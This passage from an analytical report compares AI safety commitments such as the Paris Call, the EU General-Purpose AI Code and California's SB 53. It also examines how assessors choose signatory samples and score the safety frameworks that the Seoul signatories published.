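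The list of Paris signatories depends on which government published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and six states, and says the declaration remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch list has nine companies and nine states. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Élysée and Dutch versions also include verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version does not. Anyone who draws a sample from the Paris Call should record which list they used and when.

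The United States and China did not sign, although Stanciuc reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

### Do the Dumfries House Principles have signatories?

The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are less demanding than the Paris Call. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. According to the principles, AI is an essential engine of human progress, but it must serve people and the environment, and power over it should be accountable. Caution at the frontier is common sense. Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Other principles concern the physical world, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens, more fulfilling work, and access to education.

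It is hard to think of conduct that would clearly break most of these principles. A company could release a model after a week of testing and call that prudent, because no principle specifies how long testing should last. The principles also set no deadline, and no body checks whether companies follow them.

News reports disagree on whether anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but adds that it is unclear how binding the principles are. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the discussions, named contributors but no signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) also reports that the companies helped develop the text. The foundation's account should carry more weight because it ran the discussions, so it is safer to treat the principles as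 having no signatories until it publishes a list.

The foundation describes the principles as values and limits against which people might judge their choices, and did not intend them as rules for companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative for looking beyond regulation to questions about values, according to The Straits Times. In the foundation's announcement, Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for engineers to turn the principles into practice, partly by being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. An assessor would need that kind of detail before scoring a company on the principles.

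### China's AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024, 17 companies signed China's AI Safety Commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, whose secretariat is based at a state research institute. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, none of which signed the Seoul commitments.

The companies promise to make a team responsible for safety and to manage risks throughout a model's life. They also promise to test models before release, including by red-teaming, and to protect their data and computing infrastructure. They commit to telling the public about their models' capabilities and limitations, and to supporting research on the safety of frontier systems.

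Much of this resembles the Seoul text, which also covers red-teaming, internal responsibility and public reporting. The Chinese commitments place more emphasis on data security. Unlike the Seoul signatories, however, the Chinese companies did not promise to set thresholds for severe risks, or to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Their commitments also set no deadline for publishing a safety framework. An assessor could therefore compare the two groups on testing and disclosure, but it would be unfair to mark DeepSeek down for breaking a commitment on thresholds, since it never made one.

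The commitments carry no penalty, but the companies are still regulated. Since August 2023, Chinese rules on generative AI have required security assessments and registration for many services open to the public. Those rules mainly concern content and data, while the voluntary commitments deal more with the risks of frontier models.

### The G7 code and its reports

The G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima Process. Most of its 11 actions also appear in some form among the White House commitments. Developers should assess and reduce risks, watch for misuse after release, report publicly on their models, secure them, and help users recognise AI-generated content. The G7 added work on international standards and protections for personal data and intellectual property.

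The G7 governments addressed their code to every organisation that develops advanced AI, but it has no signatories, unlike the Seoul commitments. A company can follow the code without telling anyone, and for more than a year outsiders had no standard way of finding out which companies were following it.

In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly richer countries, opened a reporting framework for the code. Participating companies fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers. The seven groups of questions cover topics such as how the company identifies risks, how it protects its systems, who is responsible for handling incidents, and what research it supports. The OECD asked for the first reports by mid-April 2025 and invites companies to update them each year. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft,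 OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT.

The reports partly solve the problem that a company's silence is weak evidence. A direct question gives the company a reason to answer, so an assessor can learn more from a blank or evasive reply than from silence when no one has asked.

The OECD does not audit the answers or set a pass mark, so a company could honestly report that it does very little and still have taken part in full. The framework has no penalty for false answers, although in some countries a company that misleads the public may break consumer-protection law, as it could with any public statement. The reports are best treated as evidence from companies about themselves, in a more convenient form than usual.

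### How does a voluntary EU code have legal effect?

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to any company that provides general-purpose AI models in the EU. The code describes one way to meet those duties, and a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

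The Act's duties depend on how advanced the model is. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), all providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of the most advanced models must also address more serious dangers, such as cyberattacks, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights and humans losing control of a model. The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models.

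The safety and security chapter resembles the Seoul commitments but adds a regulator. A company writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. For each advanced model, it must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets in advance the level of risk it will accept, tests the model and compares the results with that level. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it before going ahead and may have to restrict the model or take it off the market.

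The company must also protect the model from theft, normally use independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. There are exceptions, for example when a company can't find a qualified evaluator or when a model is similar to one that is already known to be safe. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

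The EU code fills several gaps in the Seoul text. Seoul signatories can decide that outside testing isn't appropriate, while signatories of the EU code need a specific reason to skip it. But most of the extra information goes to the AI Office. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. A regulator can therefore check compliance much better under the code than under the Seoul commitments, but an outside assessor may see little more.

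### Who signed the EU code?

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha, Almawave and LINAGORA. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta declined to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Of the 20 companies that signed the commitments at Seoul, eight are on the Commission's full list of signatories to the code and xAI is a partial signatory. The other 11 include Meta, Nvidia and Samsung Electronics.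 A missing signature isn't always a refusal, since a company that provides no general-purpose model in the EU doesn't need to sign.

The length of the list is a poor guide to how many companies have taken on the safety duties. Pleias, a French developer of small language models, signed the same code as OpenAI, but the safety chapter will not apply to it until it builds a far more powerful model. The list also changes. A European Commission page from April 2026 listed first a firm called Accexible, which is not among the 21.

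Another voluntary EU code covers the labelling of AI-generated content and is easily confused with this one. Xinhua reports that more than 180 organisations have signed the labelling code, so a company that advertises itself as a signatory of "the EU code" may have promised only to label its images and videos.

### What changed in August 2026?

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to fix problems and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also order a company to take a model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300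 million.

For models that were already on the market when the duties began, the rules become enforceable later, in August 2027, according to the Commission's press release reproduced on the page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

A signatory can depart from the code without breaking the Act, because the Act lets companies comply by other means. But a signatory that ignores the code loses its simplest way of showing that it complies, and the Commission can then investigate it under the Act. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine. If a company under scrutiny offers new commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them legally binding.

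The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused and could still offer its models in Europe, which counts against this accusation. But the prospect of closer scrutiny pressures companies to sign, so the code is less voluntary than the Seoul commitments.

The new powers also give outsiders a way to act on their findings. Anyone can now reportedly complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, and there are separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model. A researcher who finds that a company has broken a Seoul commitment can only publish the result, unless the same conduct also appears to break the AI Act, in which case the researcher can send it to a regulator too.

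It is uncertain how much the regulator will do. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

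Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matches the code. The outline is useful to an assessor, but it does not establish that OpenAI complies.

### How SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable

California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, binds companies whether or not they sign anything. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power.

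Such a company must write and publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased model weights. The law then requires the company to follow its framework. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies to failing to publish a proper framework, failing to report a serious safety incident, and making materially false or misleading statements about following the framework.

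Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing any model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon unless two particular safeguards are in place. The company then releases such a model with only one. Under the Seoul commitments, it could ignore critics who pointed this out, whereas SB 53 would let the attorney general sue the company for violating its own framework.

SB 53 gives legal force to documents that many companies first published voluntarily. Each company still decides most of what its document contains, because the law requires thresholds but sets no common level for them. A company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Companies may respond to the law by promising less, because a specific promise is easier to break than a vague one. An assessor could check for this by comparing frameworks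 from before and after January 2026.

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that the main duties cover, and far less for the largest. Penalties for several violations could add up, though, and a company might fear the lawsuit and the publicity more than the penalty.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so members of the public have to rely on other laws. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, in which the plaintiffs allege a breach of a computer-fraud act.

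### What does "signatory" mean in each case?

| Instrument | What "signatory" means | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumfries House Principles | Unclear; the organiser names only contributors | Nobody | Criticism |
| Paris Call | A company on a list that governments may update | Nobody yet | Criticism |
| China's AI Safety Commitments | One of the companies that signed through an industry alliance | No independent body | Criticism |
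| G7 code of conduct | No signatories; some companies choose to report | The OECD publishes answers but does not audit them | Criticism |
| EU Code of Practice | A company that chose this way of showing it obeys the AI Act | The AI Office | Closer scrutiny, and fines if the company broke the Act |
| SB 53 | No signatories; the law applies by definition | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |

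The significance of not signing also depends on the code. A company that did not sign the Paris Call made no commitment under it. Meta did not sign the EU code, but the AI Act still binds it, and an assessor can reasonably ask how it meets the same legal duties as the companies that signed. Giving each company a point for every signature would ignore this difference and count a Paris Call signature the same as one that a regulator can follow up.

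## How does a list of signatories become a sample?

An assessor who starts from a list of signatories still has to decide which of them to include. The assessor could keep every signatory, whatever it has done since signing, or only those that published the document they promised. The choice matters for the Seoul commitments because only 12 of the 20 signatories have published a safety framework. In one detailed assessment, the median score of those 12 is 18%. If the other eight had been included with scores of zero, the median would have been 10.5%.

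### Keeping every signatory

Wang and colleagues included all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. Even with this rule, the sample depends on the date. It would have had seven companies in August 2023 and 15 at the end of that year. A year after the first announcement, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. A survey like this can't cover companies that don't answer, but an assessor can still score them from public documents.

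After choosing the companies, Wang and colleagues counted only information the companies had released by 31 December 2024. The first signatories therefore had about 17 months to act and report what they had done, while Apple, the last to sign, had about five. Some indicators concern a particular model, so the researchers also chose a flagship model for each company, the one they judged most prominent or capable.

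They then looked for evidence on each of the 30 indicators for each of the 16 companies, which makes 480 pairs. They began with documents such as model cards, transparency reports and product policies. To find more, they put a standard question about each pair to an AI search tool and checked the pages it returned. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two researchers independently scored every pair 0 or 1. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

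If the search found nothing for a company, the company got a zero and stayed in the sample. Apple, which scored lowest, therefore counts as much towards the average as OpenAI, which scored highest.

This makes the rule well suited to finding out how many of the companies that made a promise can show they kept it. The researchers can't make the group look better by leaving out the companies that did least, and they can compare early signatories with late ones because both are in the sample.

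The rule can't establish whether signing changed what a company did. A company that already paid outsiders to report flaws in 2022 would get the same point as one that began doing so because of its promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently. Even with those reports, a sample of only signatories would contain no non-signatories to compare them with.

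### Keeping the signatories that published a framework

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, applied a narrower rule to the Seoul list. It included only companies that had published the safety framework they had promised. These were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

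They scored the frameworks available in October 2025 from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each company's overall score is a weighted average of these scores. The researchers have since revised the paper, lowering the top score from 35% to 34%, and the scores below come from the revised version.

The selection rule follows from the decision to assess only frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had made public, including research papers and the system cards that describe individual models. Large companies publish more of these, so the method could favour them. Scoring one kind of document for every company removed that advantage and made it easier to compare a small developer such as Magic with Google DeepMind. It also meant that a company without a framework could not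 be scored.

Stelling and colleagues also had to choose which document to assess. Anthropic published a second framework in December 2025 to meet legal requirements, but the researchers used version 2.2 of its older Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, because they considered it more comprehensive.

At least three of the 12 scores are based on documents that the companies have since replaced. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies chosen mainly for the capability of their models, lists newer frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all dated April 2026.

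Keeping only the companies that published a framework is a good way to compare documents. It can show which framework has the clearest thresholds, or which provisions other companies could copy. The small developers are useful too, because one of them may have written a better provision than a much larger rival.

But this rule can't be used to measure how well the Seoul signatories as a group kept their promises, because it excludes the companies that most clearly broke one. Cohere published a framework and came last with 8%, while Mistral AI isn't ranked because it published none. A company that cared only about its place in the table would do better to publish no framework than a weak one. Stelling and colleagues reduce this problem a little by naming six companies that didn't publish, but they do so in a footnote that most people who see the ranking probably won't read.

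### What did the 20 Seoul signatories publish?

The number of published frameworks has not changed since early 2025. METR (2025) counted 12 in March 2025, the month after the deadline, from the same companies that Stelling and colleagues later assessed. xAI's framework was still a draft at the time, and the company released the final version in August 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, still counted 12 developers with published frameworks in September 2026.

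Six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. METR notes that IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, but it lists neither document among the published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues omit both companies from their footnote, so their counts of 12 companies with frameworks and six without cover only 18 of the 20 signatories.

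| Signatories | What they have published | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | A safety framework | December 2025 for the full list of names (METR); September 2026 for the total of 12 (Zhu) |
| Mistral AI, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | No framework | 3 June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | No framework | February 2026 or later (Stelling and colleagues) |
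| IBM | A summary of its existing AI governance practices | August 2025 or later (METR) |
| Samsung Electronics | A safety framework for on-device AI | August 2025 or later (METR) |

The evidence that a company has not published a framework is strongest for Mistral AI and Zhipu, because the Future of Life Institute checked both by name in mid-2026. For the other four companies without one, the latest list of names is the footnote in Stelling and colleagues' revised paper, which also mentions a document from February 2026. Zhu's unchanged total suggests that none of the four had published a framework by September, but this evidence is indirect because Zhu set out to study the companies that had published, not to check on the others.

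By the simplest count, 12 of the 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments, or 60%, have therefore kept the promise to publish a framework. This count is generous in two ways.

The selection rule requires only that a framework existed by the time of the assessment, so the February 2025 deadline does not affect which companies are chosen. An assessor who enforced the deadline would have to decide whether xAI's draft was enough to meet it.

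Second, a document can count as a framework without containing everything that the signatories promised. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, all except those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. By METR's count, only six contain the thresholds and the conditions for halting both development and deployment that the companies had promised at Seoul. Those six belong to Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

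If an assessor keeps only the signatories that delivered on their commitments, the sample could be 12, nine or six companies, depending on what the assessor counts as delivery. Twelve is the easiest number to defend, because anyone can check whether a document exists, while people may disagree about whether a passage amounts to a threshold.

Some cases are still borderline. METR observes that Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus only on catastrophic ones. Cohere's covers dangers such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, and explicitly sets aside the risk of AI systems copying themselves. It is not obvious that Cohere's framework belongs on the list of frameworks for severe risks while Samsung's does not. An assessor who uses METR's list also adopts METR's judgement on such cases, and should say so.

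### How much do the missing eight companies change the average?

The 12 overall scores, from highest to lowest, are 34, 33, 24, 21, 20, 18, 18, 16, 16, 11, 10 and 8%. The median is 18%, because the two middle scores, the sixth and seventh, are both 18%. The scores add up to 229, so the mean is about 19%.

If the assessor instead keeps all 20 signatories and enters the eight missing ones as zero, the median falls to 10.5%, midway between the tenth and eleventh scores of 11% and 10%. The total is still 229, but dividing it by 20 lowers the mean to about 11.5%. Both figures fall even though no company's framework has become worse. A third option is to leave out IBM and Samsung, which published something, and enter only the other six as zero.

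| Sample | Companies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories that published a framework | 12 | 18% | 19.1% |
| The same 12, plus six non-publishers entered as zero | 18 | 13.5% | 12.7% |
| All signatories, with eight entered as zero | 20 | 10.5% | 11.5% |

For a company with no framework, a score of 0% is a lower bound. Stelling and colleagues give a framework 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject at all, but nobody has checked a document from such a company and found the subject missing. IBM's summary of its governance practices might well earn some points on the criteria for risk governance, which make up a quarter of the total weight. A company may also manage risks carefully and write little about it. The lower averages are therefore the lowest possible for the full group, given the scores of the 12.

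The Future of Life Institute's grades show why an automatic zero can be too harsh. The institute included Z.ai and Mistral AI in its sample and asked expert reviewers to grade their safety frameworks, although both companies had broken their promise to publish one. The reviewers could consider other evidence, and they gave Mistral AI an F and Z.ai a D-. The institute attributes Z.ai's grade largely to Chinese regulation rather than the company's own leadership on safety.

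However, the fall in the median doesn't depend much on the missing scores being exactly zero. The median would still be 10.5% if each of the eight companies had scored anything up to 10%, which is more than Cohere got for its published framework. To bring the median back to 18%, at least four of the eight would have to match Microsoft and Amazon, which scored 18% each. That is unlikely on an assessment that gives credit only for what companies have put in writing. The mean is more sensitive, and would be about 14.7% instead of 11.5% if all eight had scored 8%, like Cohere.

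Some results don't depend on the missing companies. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could score 51% by adopting the best provision that any of the 12 has written for each criterion. Adding companies with no provisions wouldn't change this figure, because it uses only the highest scores, but it would change the comparison with the typical company. The researchers observe that 51% is nearly three times the median of the 12, and it would be nearly five times the median of all 20 signatories.

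It is probably best to report two numbers separately. Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework, and the median score of those 12 was 18%. Readers can then see how many companies kept the promise to publish and how good the documents were, and nobody has to invent a score for a document that doesn't exist. The 18% is misleading only when someone quotes it alone as the score of "the Seoul signatories" or "AI companies".

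### SaferAI's part in writing G42's framework

Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote that SaferAI contributed to the process of writing the framework of G42, one of the companies in the sample. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI and is one of the four researchers who wrote the assessment, put it more strongly in an August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*: "we co-wrote the G42 risk management framework" (Campos, 2025). G42 came third in the assessment, with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

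G42 would have had an advantage even if the researchers scored it fairly, because the 65 criteria come from earlier work led by Campos on how AI companies should manage risk. A framework that SaferAI helped to write is likely to cover what SaferAI thinks a framework should cover. SaferAI's help may also have put G42 in the sample, since G42 qualified by publishing a framework, although it might have published one anyway.

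Excluding G42 has little effect on the group's results. The median of the remaining 11 companies is still 18%, and the mean falls from 19.1% to 18.6%. G42's third place is more doubtful. Stelling and colleagues have published their reasons for every score, with the passages they relied on, so an outsider could rescore G42's framework to check it. It would have been better still if someone with no connection to the company had done the original scoring.

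### Why a study of revisions has an even smaller sample

Some questions require more than one document from each company. Zhu examined how much readers can learn about changes to a safety framework from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the 12 developers' frameworks. Only seven developers have at least two labelled versions, so the analysis of changes was limited to them.

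| Developer | Labelled versions | Revisions between them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 8 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 |
| Meta | 2 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 1 |
| Naver | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |

Five publishers, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia, drop out because each has only one labelled version of its framework. This is not a fault. A company might leave its framework unchanged because it still works well or because nobody there has looked at it since the Paris summit, and the number of versions doesn't show which.

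The sample has shrunk from 20 signatories to 12 publishers and then to seven, and three of those, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, made 15 of the 19 revisions. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not include it when comparing different kinds of account, and that comparison covers only eight revisions. Zhu's results are good evidence about how a few large developers change their frameworks, but much weaker evidence about Seoul signatories in general.

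Selecting companies by labelled versions could also miss some of the conduct the study is about. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had changed the text of a file but kept the same web address or version label. Zhu kept these files in the collection, but a company that had changed its framework only in this way would have just one labelled version and so would not be among the seven.

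## What have assessments of signatories found?

Signatories have kept their promises unevenly, and several have since loosened the hardest one. By the end of 2024, the companies that signed the White House commitments could document about half of what they had promised. The safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit cover only a small part of what a risk manager in aviation or nuclear power would expect. When companies revised those frameworks, they weakened or dropped commitments about three times as often as they strengthened them, and they often left these reductions out of their announcements.

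### What companies could document by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues awarded the 16 White House signatories 256 of 480 possible points, a mean score of 53.3%. OpenAI met the most indicators, 25 of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple met four (13.3%). The median company met 15.

The researchers wrote a test for each indicator and refined the tests as they found disagreements. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point.

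The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average score as both 17% and 23%, because Palantir scores zero out of three on this commitment in the text but three out of three in the detailed table. The overall mean of 53.3% is correct only if it includes Palantir's three points.

The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. These zeros are stronger evidence of inaction than most of the others, because bounties need publicity to work. Salesforce runs a bug bounty and cited it as evidence that it had met its commitment, but it received no point because it did not specify that the programme covers its AI systems.

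The average score for red-teaming was 35%. Seven companies documented tests by their own staff and eight documented tests by outsiders, but only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for all the risks named in the commitment. Six companies documented no red-teaming.

The average was also 35% on the promise to help with society's greatest challenges, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. At least one of the 16 had very likely done something to help. Since the promise's wording sets no minimum, the result probably reflects a demanding test more than a broken promise.

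Companies did better on public reporting, averaging 64%, but were selective about what they reported. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models, while only five published safety evaluations.

A similar pattern appears in information sharing. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum, because each belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models. Meta claimed to have kept the promise by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only information that companies shared beyond what they told the public.

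### How much weight can the 2024 scores bear?

A company that scored zero may have done good work that it kept private, but the scoring could also be lenient. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

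The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the scores, but they would have agreed on about half if each had awarded points at random at the study's final rate. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uncertainty about how they apply to each company.

Small differences between companies therefore mean little. OpenAI beat Anthropic by 3.3 percentage points, which is one yes-or-no indicator. The ranking also depends on how the indicators are weighted. Google is ahead of Microsoft if all 30 indicators are weighted equally, but Microsoft is ahead if the eight commitments are weighted equally, because seven of the indicators are for public reporting. OpenAI's lead over Apple is 21 indicators, which is too large for any plausible rescoring to close.

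The scores describe the companies in 2024 and may no longer be accurate. For example, a company that earned no point for safety evaluations may have published some since.

*MIT Technology Review* had reached broadly similar conclusions a few months earlier, for the first anniversary of the commitments in July 2024. It found that companies had made progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but it found less evidence of progress on information sharing, rewards for reporting flaws and public reporting.

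The two reviews appear to conflict on red-teaming, which the magazine counted as a success and Wang and colleagues scored at 35%. This is probably because the magazine asked only the first seven signatories. Wang and colleagues gave those seven 12 of 21 possible points and the other nine 5 of 27. The magazine also relied on the companies' brief answers to its questions, while the researchers looked for documents.

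### How do the Seoul frameworks compare with practice in other industries?

Stelling and colleagues gave the 12 published frameworks low scores, from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. These scores don't measure whether companies broke their promises, because some of the 65 criteria go beyond what companies promised at Seoul. One criterion, for example, requires a company to state the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. The companies promised to set thresholds, but not to make them this specific. The researchers call their standard aspirational and acknowledge that older industries had decades to develop the practices behind it.

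The scorers gave each framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully it covered the subject. They weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four dimensions that count equally. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision from any of the 12 companies for each criterion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
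|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and new risks, and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting measurable thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges them and who checks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

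Overall, the imaginary company would score 54%, the average of the four ceilings.

The gap between the median and highest scores is widest in governance. G42 scored 90% for a management committee on AI risk, OpenAI for a board committee that can reverse management decisions, and Anthropic for protecting staff who report violations. Most of the other companies scored little or nothing on at least one of these. Banks and airlines have long had such arrangements, so a company could adopt them without waiting for new research.

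For risk analysis, however, even the best available provisions add up to only 39%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate in terms that an outsider could verify. They tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying what they mean. The companies may not know how to do much better, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a particular model will contribute to a catastrophe.

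Two other gaps are worrying because they concern dangers that come with little warning. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do, which may honestly reflect the state of the science but gives outsiders nothing to check.

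A company might not be able to reach 54% just by copying its peers. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with weaker models may find it easier to make ambitious promises, because they face less pressure to carry them out. OpenAI might therefore find it hard to make a promise that G42 can make easily.

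### Why vague wording lowers a score

Stelling and colleagues gave a company less credit for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it "will". Outsiders can tell when a company breaks a firm promise, but a company that says it "may consider" an audit has kept its word whether or not the audit takes place.

The researchers marked down two companies that weakened their commitments in later versions. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind promised to update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, through red-teaming and new analysis of threats. In version 3.0, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and the researchers lowered the company's score for checking that safeguards still work. xAI promised in a draft to notify law enforcement immediately in certain situations and later wrote that it "may" do so.

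Vague wording in companies' promises explains some surprising results. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues scored only the promises, and Meta's were more explicit about analysing threats and monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch also considered what the companies do, such as the safety research they publish.

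The rule lowers a company's score for writing "may", even when the company has a good reason to, such as being unsure which test will work next year. That company could still run more tests than a competitor that wrote "will". But a framework is supposed to let outsiders predict what a company will do, and they can't predict much from "may". Marking such wording down seems right, as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of how careful the company is.

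### A good framework and a missing report

These scores rate what companies wrote in their frameworks rather than their conduct. xAI scored 75%, the joint highest mark, on the criterion for telling the public about risks. It had committed in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

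The final framework, which xAI published the following month, also lacked the draft's specific capability thresholds. According to AI Lab Watch, Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds. Removing the thresholds did not breach the final framework, but outsiders could have used them to challenge Grok 4's release.

Under this method, a company can also score well for having a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. It gets credit for promising an outside audit even if it then picks an auditor with little expertise.

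The scores date from October 2025, and several companies have since published fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's more recent but less detailed *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Stelling and colleagues had found largely the same gaps.

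### What did companies change, and what did they announce?

Companies can change their commitments after assessors have scored them. Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 90% for promising to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Naver has since replaced that rule with assessments before and after launch.

To measure such changes, Zhu broke each framework into individual commitments, 710 in all, and traced them across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. A change counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how firm the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not.

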